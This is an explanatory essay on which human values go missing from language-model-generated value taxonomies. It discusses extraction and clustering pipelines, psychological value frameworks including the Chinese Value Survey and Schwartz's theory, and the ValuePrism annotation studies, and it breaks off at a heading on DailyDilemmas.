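# Whose values are missing from the value taxonomies that language models generate for alignment

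## What a machine-generated value taxonomy is, and what it is measured against

A value taxonomy is a list of named values, usually arranged in levels, from narrow ones such as "punctuality" at the bottom to broad ones such as "responsibility" at the top. Psychologists and survey researchers have drawn up such lists for decades to describe what people care about. AI researchers now draw them up to describe, test and train large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Many of the newer lists are machine-generated, meaning a language model wrote, extracted or grouped most of the entries.

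The word "value" has a stricter and a looser meaning in this work. The psychologist Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. That rules out a norm about taking off one's shoes indoors, which is too specific, and an opinion about a particular tax. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) counts any normative consideration that guides a model's response as a value, so "thoroughness" and "historical accuracy" qualify alongside honesty. Under the looser definition, a taxonomy can have thousands of entries and still omit something that millions of people value. The relevant measure is therefore coverage, the share of a stated population's values that have a matching entry in the taxonomy.

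A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. The developer then trains it further to follow instructions and behave as intended, which *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) calls post-training. Alignment training is the part of post-training that aims at good conduct. It often relies on preference data, which are records of which of two answers a person or a model preferred, or on example answers that show the intended behaviour. Some developers also publish a written description of that behaviour, such as Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec.

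### From a sentence to an entry

Most machine-generated taxonomies come from much the same sequence of steps. To use an invented example, a collection of a million posts might include this sentence from an advice forum: "I turned down the job in Toronto because my mother is seventy-eight and somebody has to live with her."

A language model, here called the extractor, reads each post and names the values in it in a few words. For this one it might return "filial piety", "family responsibility" and "self-sacrifice". Another extractor might return only "caregiving". The writer names no values, so the result depends on how much the instructions let the extractor infer. Huang and colleagues let theirs infer a model's values from the choices in its answers, but for human users they counted only values people stated outright. Under that stricter rule, an extractor might return no values for the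 Toronto sentence.

Across a million posts, the extractor will also have produced "filial duty", "duty to parents" and a dozen other variants. To remove duplicates, a program converts each label into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that labels with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then merges labels whose embeddings are close enough. Somebody has to choose the cutoff, which determines whether "duty to parents" and "respect for elders" remain separate values.

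The next step is a frequency cut-off, which deletes any value seen fewer than a set number of times. Very rare labels are often noise, and Huang and colleagues drop features that occur in only one or a few conversations to protect users' privacy. But a cut-off on raw counts can delete values that are common within a small group. Suppose one community supplies 1,000 of the million posts, one in 25 of its posts expresses filial piety, and nobody else uses the label. The count is 40, so a cut-off of 50 deletes the value, although it appears in 4% of the community's posts. If the community had supplied 10,000 posts at the same rate, the count would have been 400 and the value would have been kept.

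The program then groups the surviving labels into clusters. A common method, k-means, starts from a chosen number of centre points, assigns every label to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its labels, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. The program builds higher levels by clustering the clusters. In Huang and colleagues' scheme, the number of entries shrinks by a constant ratio from each level to the one above. With $n_{base}$ entries at the bottom, $n_{top}$ at the top and $L$ levels, the ratio is $(n_{top}/n_{base})^{1/(L-1)}$. Going from 1,000 entries to 10 in three levels gives a ratio of one tenth, so the middle level has 100 entries.

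Finally, a language model reads the members of each cluster and writes a name and description, which people may edit. "Filial piety" could sit under "family bonds", and "family bonds" under "social values". Anyone who looks only at the top level will not find the story of the mother in Toronto, or anything that obviously represents her.

The order of the steps varies. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) cluster texts first, have a model summarise each cluster, and only then remove duplicates and drop clusters with little support. A rare value can survive this process by joining a well-populated cluster, though it may lose its name. A cut-off applied before clustering would delete it. Mistakes at the extraction step are worse than later ones. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which uses a similar procedure to build a general list of concepts, explains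 that this is because clustering can remove synonyms afterwards, but no later step can recover a concept that the extractor never named.

### Whose values a list describes

Some of these taxonomies are lists of human values written by a model. Their makers ask a language model which values are relevant to a situation, or run an extractor over text that people have written. If a population values filial piety and the list omits it, the list is wrong about that population.

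Other taxonomies record the values that models express in their own answers, and gaps in these are harder to interpret. If filial piety is missing, the model may never appeal to it, in which case the list is accurate and any fault lies with the model. It may also be missing because no user in the sample asked about an ageing parent, or because the extractor filed the relevant answers under something else. It is also an open question, as Ye and colleagues point out, whether a construct such as "values" means the same thing for a language model as for a person. *Value Compass Benchmarks* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2025) allows for this uncertainty by scoring models on two human frameworks and, separately, on a value system built for language models.

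In either sort of list, describing a value is different from endorsing it. If a user asks for a prayer and the model writes one, an extractor may well return "religious devotion". Huang and colleagues found this case when they checked their extractor by hand, and concluded that accommodating a request is not the same as endorsing the viewpoint in it. People's reports have the same ambiguity. A post that reads "in our family the eldest son stays with his parents" could come from somebody who approves of the custom or somebody who objects to it. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked more than 700 participants in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore what they personally considered important and what they believed their community expected. The two sets of answers were similar but not identical.

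Including a value on the list also doesn't mean recommending it. The taxonomy from Huang and colleagues contains "dominance" and "amorality", which appeared in a tiny fraction of conversations and helped the researchers spot attempts to get round the model's safeguards. Whether a value is on the list, how much weight it gets, and whether it ought to be there are therefore separate questions. Weight here means how often a listed value appears in the data, or how often it takes priority when it conflicts with another. Counting can in principle settle the first two questions, but the third requires an argument about how a model should behave.

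Researchers use value lists to build tests and training data, so a value missing from the list gets no test scenario, label or training example of its own. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, used a single list of 66 values, drawn from Anthropic's constitution, in most of the common ways. They wrote test scenarios in which two values from the list call for different actions. They labelled existing preference data by picking out pairs of answers in which one served a given value clearly better than the other. They produced training examples, starting from 5,000 synthetic prompts for each value. They also examined whether the similarity of the values in a set of written principles predicts how well a model trained on that set withstands hostile prompts.

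### Three descriptions of what people value

Identifying what a taxonomy is missing requires an independent account of what people value. Researchers usually take this account from three frameworks in psychology and survey research.

Schwartz's theory names ten basic values, which he derives from people's biological needs, the requirements of coordinated social interaction, and the survival and welfare of groups. A refined version has nineteen. The ten values form a circle, in this order: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Adjacent values share a motive, while opposite values tend to conflict, as when pursuing one's own success gets in the way of helping others. Two dimensions summarise the circle: one contrasts power and achievement with universalism and benevolence, and the other contrasts self-direction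 and stimulation with security, conformity and tradition. Schwartz intended the ten to include every core value recognised in cultures around the world.

Good Medicine reproduces a short version of his questionnaire, in which respondents read brief portraits of people and rate on a six-point scale how much each person is like them. One portrait describes somebody who believes in always showing respect to parents and older people, and who thinks it is important to be obedient. The rating for this portrait counts towards conformity.

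The World Values Survey is a series of national surveys of beliefs and values. Its *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) places dozens of societies on two axes. The first runs from traditional to secular-rational values and measures how large a role religious doctrine plays. Societies at the traditional end also tend to stress ties between parents and children, deference to authority and national pride. This axis is based partly on how far respondents think abortion can ever be justified. The second runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values. It is based partly on which goals respondents consider most important for their country, chosen from a set that includes fighting rising prices and protecting freedom of speech. The axes compare whole societies, so a taxonomy could match both and still lack most of the particular values that people in those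 societies would name.

Moral foundations theory is narrower because it covers only moral judgment. In this theory, moral judgment rests on several distinct foundations, originally care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. A recent revision of its questionnaire splits fairness into equality and proportionality. A typical item measures loyalty by having people rate how relevant someone's betrayal of their group is when deciding whether something is right or wrong. Ambition and pleasure, which are on Schwartz's circle, have no corresponding foundation.

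Comparing a taxonomy with any of these three frameworks requires a mapping, which matches the entries in one list to those in the other. Filial piety, the respect and care that children owe their parents, is a good test of a mapping because none of the frameworks has a separate heading for it. In moral foundations theory alone, it could reasonably go under authority, loyalty or care.

### Five ways for a value to be missing

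A value such as filial piety is absent from a taxonomy when no entry at any level matches it. This happens because the source texts never mentioned it, the extractor missed it, or the cut-off removed it. To find the gap, someone has to check the taxonomy against a separate record of what a population values, item by item, because reading the taxonomy alone will not reveal it.

More often, the value has probably been merged into a broader entry. *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023) lists "honoring parents and elders" as one of four items under conformity, along with politeness, obedience and self-discipline. A person's score for a value is the average of their ratings for its items, on a scale where 3 means "important" and 6 means "very important". Somebody who gives honouring parents a 6 and the other three items a 2 gets the same score, 3, as somebody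 who gives all four a 3. The score hides how much more the first person values honouring parents, and a machine-generated cluster called "family bonds" would hide the same kind of difference.

Filial piety can also have its own entry in a taxonomy and hardly ever occur in the data. Huang and colleagues place it in a long tail where three quarters of the values each appear less than 0.04% of the time, while "helpfulness" appears in 23.4% of conversations. Their taxonomy includes filial piety, but its weight is close to zero. Rarity also limits which values can be included in preference datasets. When Liu and colleagues tried to assemble 4,000 preference pairs for each of the 66 values on their list, they had to drop 17 values because public preference data contained too few examples.

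Sometimes a taxonomy includes a value but defines it as a different culture would. Schwartz explains conformity as subordinating oneself to people one deals with often, such as parents, teachers and bosses, and adds that conformity values promote cooperation in order to avoid bad outcomes for oneself. In their four-country study, Yao and colleagues gave participants the sample answer that Singaporean society encourages people to look after their parents' welfare as a family duty. Both statements concern what children owe their parents, but only the Singaporean one is about the parents' welfare. A model trained on Schwartz's explanation could learn to recommend obedience where a family expected care. Short English labels make this kind of mismatch more likely, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may underrepresent other cultures' perspectives.

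Last, a value can be listed, common and properly defined, and still be outweighed every time it conflicts with another value. Asked about the job in Toronto, a model might acknowledge the duty to the mother at length and then advise taking the job, and do the same in every similar case. Conflict scenarios are the natural way to detect this. Liu and colleagues score how far a model's actions in each scenario serve a given value, from 0 to 1, and average over all the scenarios that involve it; a value that is always outweighed would score near 0. The scenarios need to cover a wide range of subjects, though, because priorities change with the subject. In the data from Yao and colleagues, self-direction gets much more relative emphasis than conformity on personal life choices (0.361 against 0.115), but less on law, rights and social justice (0.153 against 0.201). If a test included only career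 dilemmas, its results could easily suggest that a value is always outweighed when that is true only of career decisions.

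## What the human frameworks leave out themselves

A taxonomy could match all three frameworks and still have no entry for filial piety, which none of them lists separately. Checking a taxonomy against a human framework can't reveal values that are missing from both. A framework's gaps depend a good deal on who wrote the questions, as researchers found in the 1980s when they replaced Western questions with Chinese ones.

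### A value survey written from Chinese sources

In the 1970s the Dutch researcher Geert Hofstede analysed more than 100,000 questionnaires about work values that IBM had collected from its employees in 40 countries. He averaged the answers by country and used factor analysis, which finds groups of questions whose scores rise and fall together. He found four dimensions: power distance (how far people accept unequal power), uncertainty avoidance (how much ambiguity bothers them), individualism versus collectivism, and masculinity versus femininity (roughly, competition versus care). The psychologist Michael Bond did a country-level analysis of students' answers from nine countries to the Rokeach Value Survey, an American list of 36 values. He also found four dimensions, and each correlated with one of Hofstede's.

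The match looked like confirmation, but Hofstede (2019) recalls that he and Bond also wondered whether it arose because both of them were Western researchers. To find out, Bond, who worked in Hong Kong, designed the Chinese Value Survey with help from Chinese colleagues. Its 40 items include filial piety, thrift, having a sense of shame, protecting one's "face" and chastity in women. Respondents rate the importance of each item on a nine-point scale. Local collaborators gave the survey to university students in 22 countries (Hofstede counts 23), and the team published the results in 1987 under the name Chinese Culture Connection.

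The country averages again produced four factors, which the team called Integration, Confucian Work Dynamism, Human-Heartedness and Moral Discipline. Three of them correlated strongly with Hofstede's power distance, individualism and masculinity. Confucian Work Dynamism, on which values such as thrift and persistence count positively, correlated with none of his dimensions, but it did correlate at 0.70 with countries' economic growth between 1965 and 1984. Nothing in the Chinese data corresponded to uncertainty avoidance. Hofstede explains both gaps by saying that each questionnaire lacked the relevant questions. He adds that each missing dimension was as important as the other four for understanding how the countries differed.

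This shows directly that who writes a value list affects what it can detect. It also shows that two lists can agree because they share an omission. Before 1987, a researcher comparing Hofstede's dimensions with Bond's Rokeach results would have found a complete match and no sign that anything was missing.

The evidence for the four factors is weaker than the evidence for the general lesson. Bond's team looked for patterns among 40 items using only 22 country averages, and all the respondents were students. Matthews (2000), in *The Chinese Value Survey*, gave the questionnaire to 151 ethnically Chinese students at universities in South Australia and found four groupings quite different from those of Bond's team. Part of the disagreement may come from the method, since Matthews compared individuals and Bond's team compared countries, and a pattern among countries need not appear among the people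 in any one of them. But when other researchers later gave the survey to Taiwanese, German-speaking and English-speaking samples, none of the published groupings fitted any sample, including the Taiwanese one.

Researchers have disputed the new dimension too. Hofstede renamed it long-term versus short-term orientation and added it to his model as its fifth dimension. *Hofstede's fifth dimension* (2010) reports a very similar dimension in answers to ten World Values Survey questions from 38 countries, so the Western survey already contained suitable questions. But the researchers picked those questions because they seemed to capture long-term orientation, an idea that came from the Chinese survey. In *A Reconsideration of Hofstede's Fifth Dimension*, Minkov, Bond and colleagues (2018) argued that the dimension lacks theoretical coherence and used data from 54 countries to propose a replacement,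 flexibility versus monumentalism.

The 40 items are probably more useful than the four factors for auditing a value taxonomy. Filial piety is the first item on the questionnaire but has no factor of its own. Matthews recounts that the original team placed it in Integration with a negative sign, so countries scoring high on that factor tended to rate filial piety lower. Protecting face and respect for tradition also had negative signs, in Confucian Work Dynamism. An auditor who looked only for the names of the four factors would not know to check for any of these values. Even the 40 items may be incomplete, since *A classification of Chinese culture* (Fan, 2000) built on them to produce a list of 71.

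### Schwartz's list, from ten values to nineteen

Schwartz set out to avoid this sort of omission. One of the four questions in *Universals in the content and structure of values* (Schwartz, 1992) is whether anyone can identify a comprehensive set of values. He thought the existing lists fell short, and later criticised Rokeach's for having no tradition or power values. After deriving his own ten values, he reported that "virtually all" the items on lists from different cultures, including the Chinese Culture Connection's, fit under one of them.

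The first evidence came from 20 countries, mainly from schoolteachers and university students. *Universals in the content and structure of values* calls the meaning of most of the values "reasonably equivalent across most groups". *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (Schwartz, 1994) drew on 97 samples from 44 countries, and by 2012 there were 344 samples from 83 countries. No other framework discussed here has had its list of values tested so widely.

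Researchers in 18 countries tested whether the ten values leave out any broad motive. They added locally important items that they thought the questionnaire might lack, and assigned each one in advance to one of the ten values. The new items correlated with the other items for their assigned values, and no eleventh value appeared. No test can prove that a list covers every human motive, but the theory could have failed this one, so the result is real evidence that no broad motive is missing. It is much weaker evidence about specific values. An item like filial piety can correlate well with politeness and obedience and still be something a person would want to see named.

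The meaning of particular words also varies more than the overall picture suggests. *Identifying culture-specifics in the content and structure of values* covers 88 samples from 40 countries and finds 44 single values whose meaning is highly consistent. But in the average sample, about 16% of the single values, or nine of the questionnaire's 56 items, grouped with a different broad value from the one the theory predicted. Mapping a taxonomy's entries to Schwartz's values once, in English, will therefore probably produce some matches that are wrong for some populations.

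The first questionnaire was also hard for many people to answer. It asks respondents to rate abstract terms, such as "social justice", as guiding principles in their lives, and Schwartz acknowledges that people with little or no education struggle with it. He developed the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which uses short descriptions of people, to address this. *Extending the Cross-Cultural Validity of the Theory of Basic Human Values*, by Schwartz, Melech and colleagues, tested it on representative samples of 3,210 people in South Africa and 5,867 in Italy, and on 840 Ugandan girls aged 13 and 14. The values formed roughly the predicted circle in all three groups. The paper describes this as extending the theory to cultures "previously beyond its range", acknowledging that the earlier evidence had left some populations out.

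However, the easier questionnaire, which suited people with less schooling, left out a value that the original had at least asked about. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012) note in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* that none of the easier questionnaire's 40 portraits deals with face, the protection of one's public image and prestige. The European Social Survey uses an even shorter version, and Saris, Knoppen and Schwartz report in *Operationalizing the Theory of Human Values* that the ten values were hard to tell apart in early tests of it.

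The same 2012 paper replaced the ten values with nineteen. Schwartz had always regarded values as a continuum, like the colours on a colour wheel, and in 1992 had called his division of it "arbitrary". To find better places to divide it, the team examined maps of the earlier samples, in which items that people rate similarly lie close together, and checked whether any of the ten values seemed to contain two or more distinct clusters. They split self-direction into independence of thought and independence of action, and security into personal and societal security. A new questionnaire, given to 6,059 people in 15 samples from ten countries, supported the nineteen-way division.

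Most of the nineteen values are subdivisions of this kind, but two, face and humility, count as new. Face had been part of power, which included the item "preserving my public image". On the maps, the face items lay closer to security than the items about wealth and control did, which makes sense if people guard their reputation mainly to avoid harm. Humility had been part of tradition and now has its own place between conformity and benevolence.

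Face and humility had both been on the Chinese list since 1987, as "protecting your face" and "humbleness". Schwartz knew that list and had placed its items under his ten headings, but he and his colleagues did not treat these two as separate values until 2012. This is a good reason to be suspicious of reports that every item on a local list "fits" a broader framework, since nearly anything will fit if the headings are broad enough. The team also worked from answers to existing questions, so they could separate values that earlier questionnaires had lumped together but could not discover one that nobody had asked about.

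The refined list seems to describe Chinese respondents fairly well. In *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave the current questionnaire to 9,590 people in China aged 11 to 60 and could measure all nineteen values consistently. The values broadly kept their circular arrangement, although some sat in distinctively Chinese positions. Respondents cared most about societal security and least about the two kinds of power. This is good evidence that the nineteen values exist in China, but the study was not designed to look for values missing from the list.

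### Whether the scores can be compared

So far the issue has been whether a value is on the list. Comparing how much weight different populations give it requires something more, called measurement invariance: the questionnaire has to measure the same thing in each group. Researchers usually test this with a model of how people answer,

$$x = \tau + \lambda\eta + \varepsilon$$

where $x$ is a person's answer to an item, $\eta$ is how strongly they hold the underlying value, $\lambda$ (the loading) is how closely the item tracks that value, $\tau$ (the intercept) is the item's baseline, and $\varepsilon$ is noise.

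There are three levels of invariance. At the weakest, the same items belong to the same values in every group. At the next level, the loadings are also equal, which allows researchers to compare how a value relates to things such as age. Comparing averages requires equal intercepts as well. Suppose people in two countries hold conformity equally strongly, at $\eta = 3$, and the loading of an item about respecting parents is 0.8 in both. In one country everybody learns to agree with such statements out of good manners, so the intercept there is 2 instead of 1. The average answer will be 4.4 in that country and 3.4 in the other, so that country will appear to value conformity more when it doesn't.

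Scores on moral foundations questionnaires have been hard to compare across societies. In 2019, Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz tested the short form of the original questionnaire in 30 societies. They found the same five foundations in Western and non-Western societies, but the loadings, which measure how strongly each question is related to its foundation, differed. The questionnaire therefore met only the weakest level of measurement invariance, which supports using the five foundations as a list of headings but not ranking countries by their scores.

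Atari and colleagues developed the revised questionnaire, MFQ-2, in a 2023 study of 25 populations. *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (Howard, Su and Fraser, 2026) reports that populations in that study differed least on equality, care and proportionality and most on authority, loyalty and purity. Purity got more support outside Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. The results also cast doubt on a popular division of the foundations into those that protect individuals and those that bind groups together. A taxonomy that covered care and fairness thoroughly but barely covered purity would therefore neglect one of the values on which populations differ most.

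Asking people what is relevant to right and wrong takes for granted where the line between moral and non-moral matters falls, and a better questionnaire may not solve this more basic difficulty. Howard and colleagues cite research in which Hindu participants drew that line differently from others, and in which Muslim and Mormon participants treated religious norms as moral while Jewish participants did not.

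The World Values Survey has the widest reach of the three frameworks. The International Household Survey Network's catalogue describes it as the only academic study to cover the full range from very poor to very rich countries in all major cultural zones. Its seventh wave included 66 countries. Vinken notes in *East Asian Value Surveys* that many East Asian countries take part in several international value surveys, but taking part in a survey is different from writing its questions.

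In *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey* (2016), the political scientists Alemán and Woods tested whether the survey's two main axes were comparable between countries. They concluded that the axes were comparable only among a small number of rich democracies, if at all. Welzel and Inglehart, who had developed the axes, replied the same year in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*. They argued that an index should be judged by whether its country scores are related to other features of those countries, such as their political institutions, in the way the theory predicts, and that its items don't need to correlate among the individuals in each country.

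That may be a fair defence of ranking countries on the two axes, but it is less help in checking a value taxonomy. Someone checking a taxonomy needs to know what the people in a population value, and a country's average could reveal little about that even if it predicted the country's institutions very well.

Schwartz also objects to the questions about national goals that form part of the survival versus self-expression axis. Replacing "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs" substantially changes how many people count as materialists, and the direction of the change depends on whether inflation or unemployment is the bigger problem at the time. He also notes that one person might choose "protecting freedom of speech" out of tolerance, while another might be an intolerant member of a fringe group who fears the government. Even if a taxonomy's entries mapped neatly to such questions,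 an auditor would find it hard to tell which values they matched.

The frameworks don't agree especially well with one another either. Howard and colleagues had three language models assign each of 239 World Values Survey questions to a moral foundation or to none, and kept only the questions where at least two models agreed on a foundation, which left 88. They compared the resulting country scores with MFQ-2 scores in the 15 countries that had both. The two sets of scores ranked countries similarly on purity, loyalty and authority, with rank correlations of at least 0.84. For the other foundations, including care and fairness, the correlations were weak or negative. The models may have matched the questions badly, or the World Values Survey may have too few questions about care and fairness to measure them. In either case, a taxonomy could match a population well on one survey and badly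 on the other.

### Starting from the dictionary

Another way to build a list of values is to start from a language's existing words, on the assumption that speakers have a word for any value they care about. Researchers go through a dictionary, pick out the words that could name a value, remove near-duplicates and ask people how important each one is as a guiding principle in their lives. Factor analysis then groups the words. The researchers still decide which words count, but they don't need to start with a theory of human motives.

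Aavik and Allik did this for Estonian in *The Structure of Estonian Personal Values* (2002) and found six groups: benevolence, self-enhancement, broadmindedness, hedonism, conservatism and self-realization. Most of these have clear counterparts in Schwartz's theory. Broadmindedness formed its own group in the Estonian ratings, whereas in Schwartz's original questionnaire it is a single item under universalism, alongside social justice, protecting the environment and several others. In *Values in a Cross-Cultural Triangle* (2016), De Raad and colleagues compared Dutch, Austrian and Spanish lists that researchers had built in the same way.

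These are all European languages, and the method's results depend heavily on the language used. Chinese has an everyday word for filial piety, *xiao*, whereas English needs a slightly bookish phrase that a search for single words would miss. A dictionary also doesn't record how many people hold a value. The method is still a useful check on theory-based lists because its mistakes are likely to differ from theirs. Some researchers have since applied the same logic to text written by language models.

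### How much a match is worth

A machine-generated taxonomy that covers all of Schwartz's values agrees with Schwartz but may still be incomplete, just as Hofstede's agreement with the Rokeach results in the early 1980s didn't show that his four dimensions were complete. A language model may also reproduce Schwartz's values from writing about the theory rather than from independently learning what people care about. The three main articles on the theory already had more than 8,200 citations by April 2012, according to Schwartz and colleagues, so a model trained on a large share of the world's writing has very likely been trained on a good deal about these values.

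People who use these frameworks can reasonably reply that the instruments rest on answers from people in dozens of countries, and that the tests are published, including those with poor results. Critics know that 16% of single values fall outside their predicted place because Schwartz's own research programme reported it. A model-generated taxonomy usually has no comparable evidence behind it, so it would be odd to reject the better-tested list for its known faults.

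That is a good reason to keep using the frameworks, but it supports some conclusions more than others. If a taxonomy has nothing corresponding to tradition or purity, the auditor has found a real gap, because researchers have shown that people in many countries hold those values. The auditor learns much less from a taxonomy that matches all nineteen of Schwartz's values. The next step would be to test such a taxonomy against items chosen by people outside the Western research tradition, starting with the 40 items of the Chinese Value Survey.

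## Lists of human values written by a model

The most direct way to get a list of human values from a language model is to describe a situation and ask which values matter in it. Researchers based mainly at the University of Washington did this on a large scale with OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024, producing two datasets, ValuePrism and DailyDilemmas. Both are early work for the field, and nobody seems to have repeated either with a model from 2025 or 2026.

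Researchers have used newer models to extract values from other texts. Yao and colleagues had GPT-5.4 pick out up to five value principles from each answer in a collection of people's conversations with chatbots. *VAL-Bench* (2025) had GPT-4.1 name up to five values behind an answer and told it to use common phrasing, which could easily turn "filial piety" into "family". Neither project gave a newer model GPT-4's original task, so it is hard to know which of GPT-4's gaps newer models still have.

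### ValuePrism and its situations

*Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) took its situations from the public demo of Delphi, an earlier model that judged whether actions were right or wrong. Users had typed in 1.3 million situations. The team removed those that were badly formed or unrelated to morality, cut the toxic and sexually explicit ones to about 5%, and kept 31,000.

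People who type into such a demo are often testing it. When the team grouped similar situations, the largest group, with 732 members, was about stealing bread to relieve hunger. Giving to charity came next with 81, followed by killing or saving mosquitoes with 77, and killing a bear and the trolley problem with 68 each. The paper also lists ten examples chosen almost at random, including giving a Bluetooth speaker to a school for the deaf. These situations are hardly representative of the decisions people face in their lives, and a value is unlikely to come up unless a situation calls for it.

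For each situation, the team asked GPT-4 for "any and all potentially relevant values that people may hold", including opposing ones. They asked separately for rights (claims people have against others) and duties (obligations people owe). GPT-4 also explained each entry and labelled it as supporting the action, opposing it, or possibly either.

| | Total | Distinct | Average per situation |
|---|---|---|---|
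| Values | 97,700 | 4,200 | 3.15 |
| Rights | 49,000 | 4,600 | 1.58 |
| Duties | 71,600 | 12,800 | 2.31 |

The paper's total of 218,000 values, rights and duties therefore includes repeats. The list of distinct values has 4,200 entries, including "tradition", "cultural preservation" and "respect for authority".

Another of the ten examples is calling your dad on his birthday. GPT-4 listed three values (family bonds, happiness and respect), no rights, and two duties (to care for the father's emotional well-being and to show appreciation). None of these is wrong, but the explanations are about making the father feel loved. A reader who thinks of a child's obligations to a parent as a lifelong debt, or as a matter of obedience, would not find that idea in them.

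### What the crowdworkers could and couldn't show

To check the data, Sorensen and colleagues showed a tenth of the situations, about 3,000, to workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Three workers reviewed each situation. All three rated 91% of the values, rights and duties as good and accepted 87% of the labels for support or opposition. The standard was lenient, because workers judged whether somebody else could find an explanation reasonable, even if they disagreed with it themselves. That standard suits a dataset meant to hold opposing views, and the result is good evidence that GPT-4 rarely wrote nonsense.

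The team also asked the workers to add any values, rights or duties that GPT-4 had missed. The workers did so 0.35% of the time. If that rate is per worker and situation, they made about 30 suggestions in 9,000 opportunities.

The workers' few additions are weak evidence that GPT-4's lists were nearly complete. Thinking of a missing value is much harder than judging one already listed, and a worker who is paid by the task finishes sooner by leaving the box empty. Sorensen and colleagues cite the same difficulty to explain why they used GPT-4. They note that checking an answer is often easier than producing one, and that they found it quite hard to write a comprehensive set of values for a situation. Their own lists were more accurate, but GPT-4's were often broader. If people struggle to write such lists, they will add little to an existing one even if it is incomplete.

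An experiment in the same paper supports this explanation. Kaleido, a smaller model trained on ValuePrism, generates 100 candidate values, rights and duties for a situation and then drops the irrelevant and repetitive ones. A version set to give longer lists kept 11.1 entries on average, compared with 7.0 for GPT-4. When workers compared the two lists for 200 situations, they judged Kaleido's to have better coverage 86.1% of the time. So people who would seldom have thought of a missing value could apparently tell that GPT-4's list lacked something once they saw a fuller one.

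The 86.1% is probably too high, since people tend to prefer longer answers, as the paper points out. Kaleido had also learned from GPT-4's output, so its extra entries came from much the same vocabulary. The experiment suggests that GPT-4's list for any one situation was incomplete, but it can't reveal values missing from the whole dataset.

A second study of the same data gives the strongest reason to distrust the 0.35%. The team recruited 613 people through CloudResearch, a service that can target particular demographic groups, and collected 31,000 ratings of 683 values, rights and duties in 100 situations. This time people said whether they personally agreed with each entry and whether they had a perspective that was missing. They agreed 81% of the time and reported a missing perspective 30% of the time, more than 80 times as often as workers in the first study suggested a missing value.

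The 30% figure is also hard to interpret, because many of the people it counts wrote only "Yes" without naming a perspective, and others gave answers too general to identify a particular value, such as "do what is correct". The two studies also asked different questions, since a list can omit someone's opinion without omitting a value. Neither number is a usable estimate of coverage, because the result went from 0.35% to 30% when the wording and participants changed.

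Both studies also fixed the situations beforehand. Participants could say that GPT-4 had overlooked something about killing a mosquito, but they had no way to report that the situations left out a whole area of their lives.

A third check avoided some of these problems by starting from an outside list. Sorensen and colleagues extracted 41 rights from the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights and looked for each among the rights in ValuePrism. They found all but one, the protection of people's privacy, home, honour and reputation. This is the right kind of test for omissions, although it covers only rights, and the declaration must have appeared many times in GPT-4's training data.

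Some of the matches are loose, though. The declaration calls the family "the natural and fundamental group unit of society" and says it is entitled to protection. The team matched this to "the right to protection", which doesn't mention the family. They matched the right to practise a religion, including through worship and observance, to "right to form one's own beliefs". Somebody who cares about public worship would probably count its absence as a gap.

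Even so, the ValuePrism team did more to look for omissions than several later groups. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) used GPT-4o to assign only one value to each option in real dilemmas from Reddit, and two of its authors judged whether 800 of those values were appropriate. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), two reviewers each accepted the value labels on about 86% of more than 1,100 sentences from models' answers to medical cases, but they did not look for missing labels. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) states that its human check measures only precision, the share of the labels found that are correct. An extractor that returned only "honesty", and only for texts plainly about honesty, would have perfect precision while missing almost all the values in a varied set of texts.

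### Who the 613 annotators were

The CloudResearch study was also meant to find out whose values ValuePrism represents. The team found no significant difference between demographic groups in how often people agreed with GPT-4's entries or reported a missing perspective. That could mean the lists suit everyone about equally well, but the groups may have been too small to reveal a difference.

All the participants lived in the United States. The breakdown by religion covers 468 of them, including 228 Christians, 98 agnostics, 77 atheists, 7 Buddhists, 7 Jews, 3 Hindus and 2 Muslims. Christians agreed with 80.5% of the entries, with a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. For the three Hindus, the standard error was 23.7 points. Under the usual 5% standard, a simple comparison of the two groups would detect only a difference of at least

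$$1.96\sqrt{0.026^2 + 0.237^2} \approx 0.47$$

or 47 points. Hindus could have agreed with as little as a third of the entries and the difference would still have counted as insignificant. The published standard errors are probably too wide, because they appear to treat each person as giving a single yes-or-no answer, when each gave about 50 ratings. But narrower errors wouldn't make three people a reasonable sample of American Hindus, let alone of Hindus elsewhere.

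Two groups can also have similar average agreement while agreeing with different entries. Conservatives agreed with 80.0% of the entries and liberals with 82.6%, but they were sometimes far apart on individual entries. For example, 8 of 9 conservatives but only 4 of 16 liberals agreed that personal responsibility counted against giving people things for free. All 19 liberals but only 9 of 14 conservatives accepted an entry about the right to life in the case of selling weapons to Saudi Arabia. These examples were selected as some of the most extreme in the paper, so they aren't typical.

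The statistical tests were also cautious. The team ran 32 of them, and two results would have been significant on their own. Men were more likely than others to report a missing perspective, and straight people were less likely. Neither result was significant after the team corrected for the number of tests. This correction is standard because one or two false positives are expected in 32 tests, but it also makes real differences easier to miss, which matters more to someone looking for gaps. Bisexual participants reported a missing perspective 56.5% of the time, compared with 29.1% for straight participants. This could be chance, since there were only 35 bisexual participants, but it would have been worth asking them what was missing.

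Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They warn that GPT-4's values may be limited to those of majority groups, and they hope to extend the study to other countries. Their findings are compatible with ValuePrism representing many groups well, but give little reason to believe that it does.

### DailyDilemmas and its 301 values

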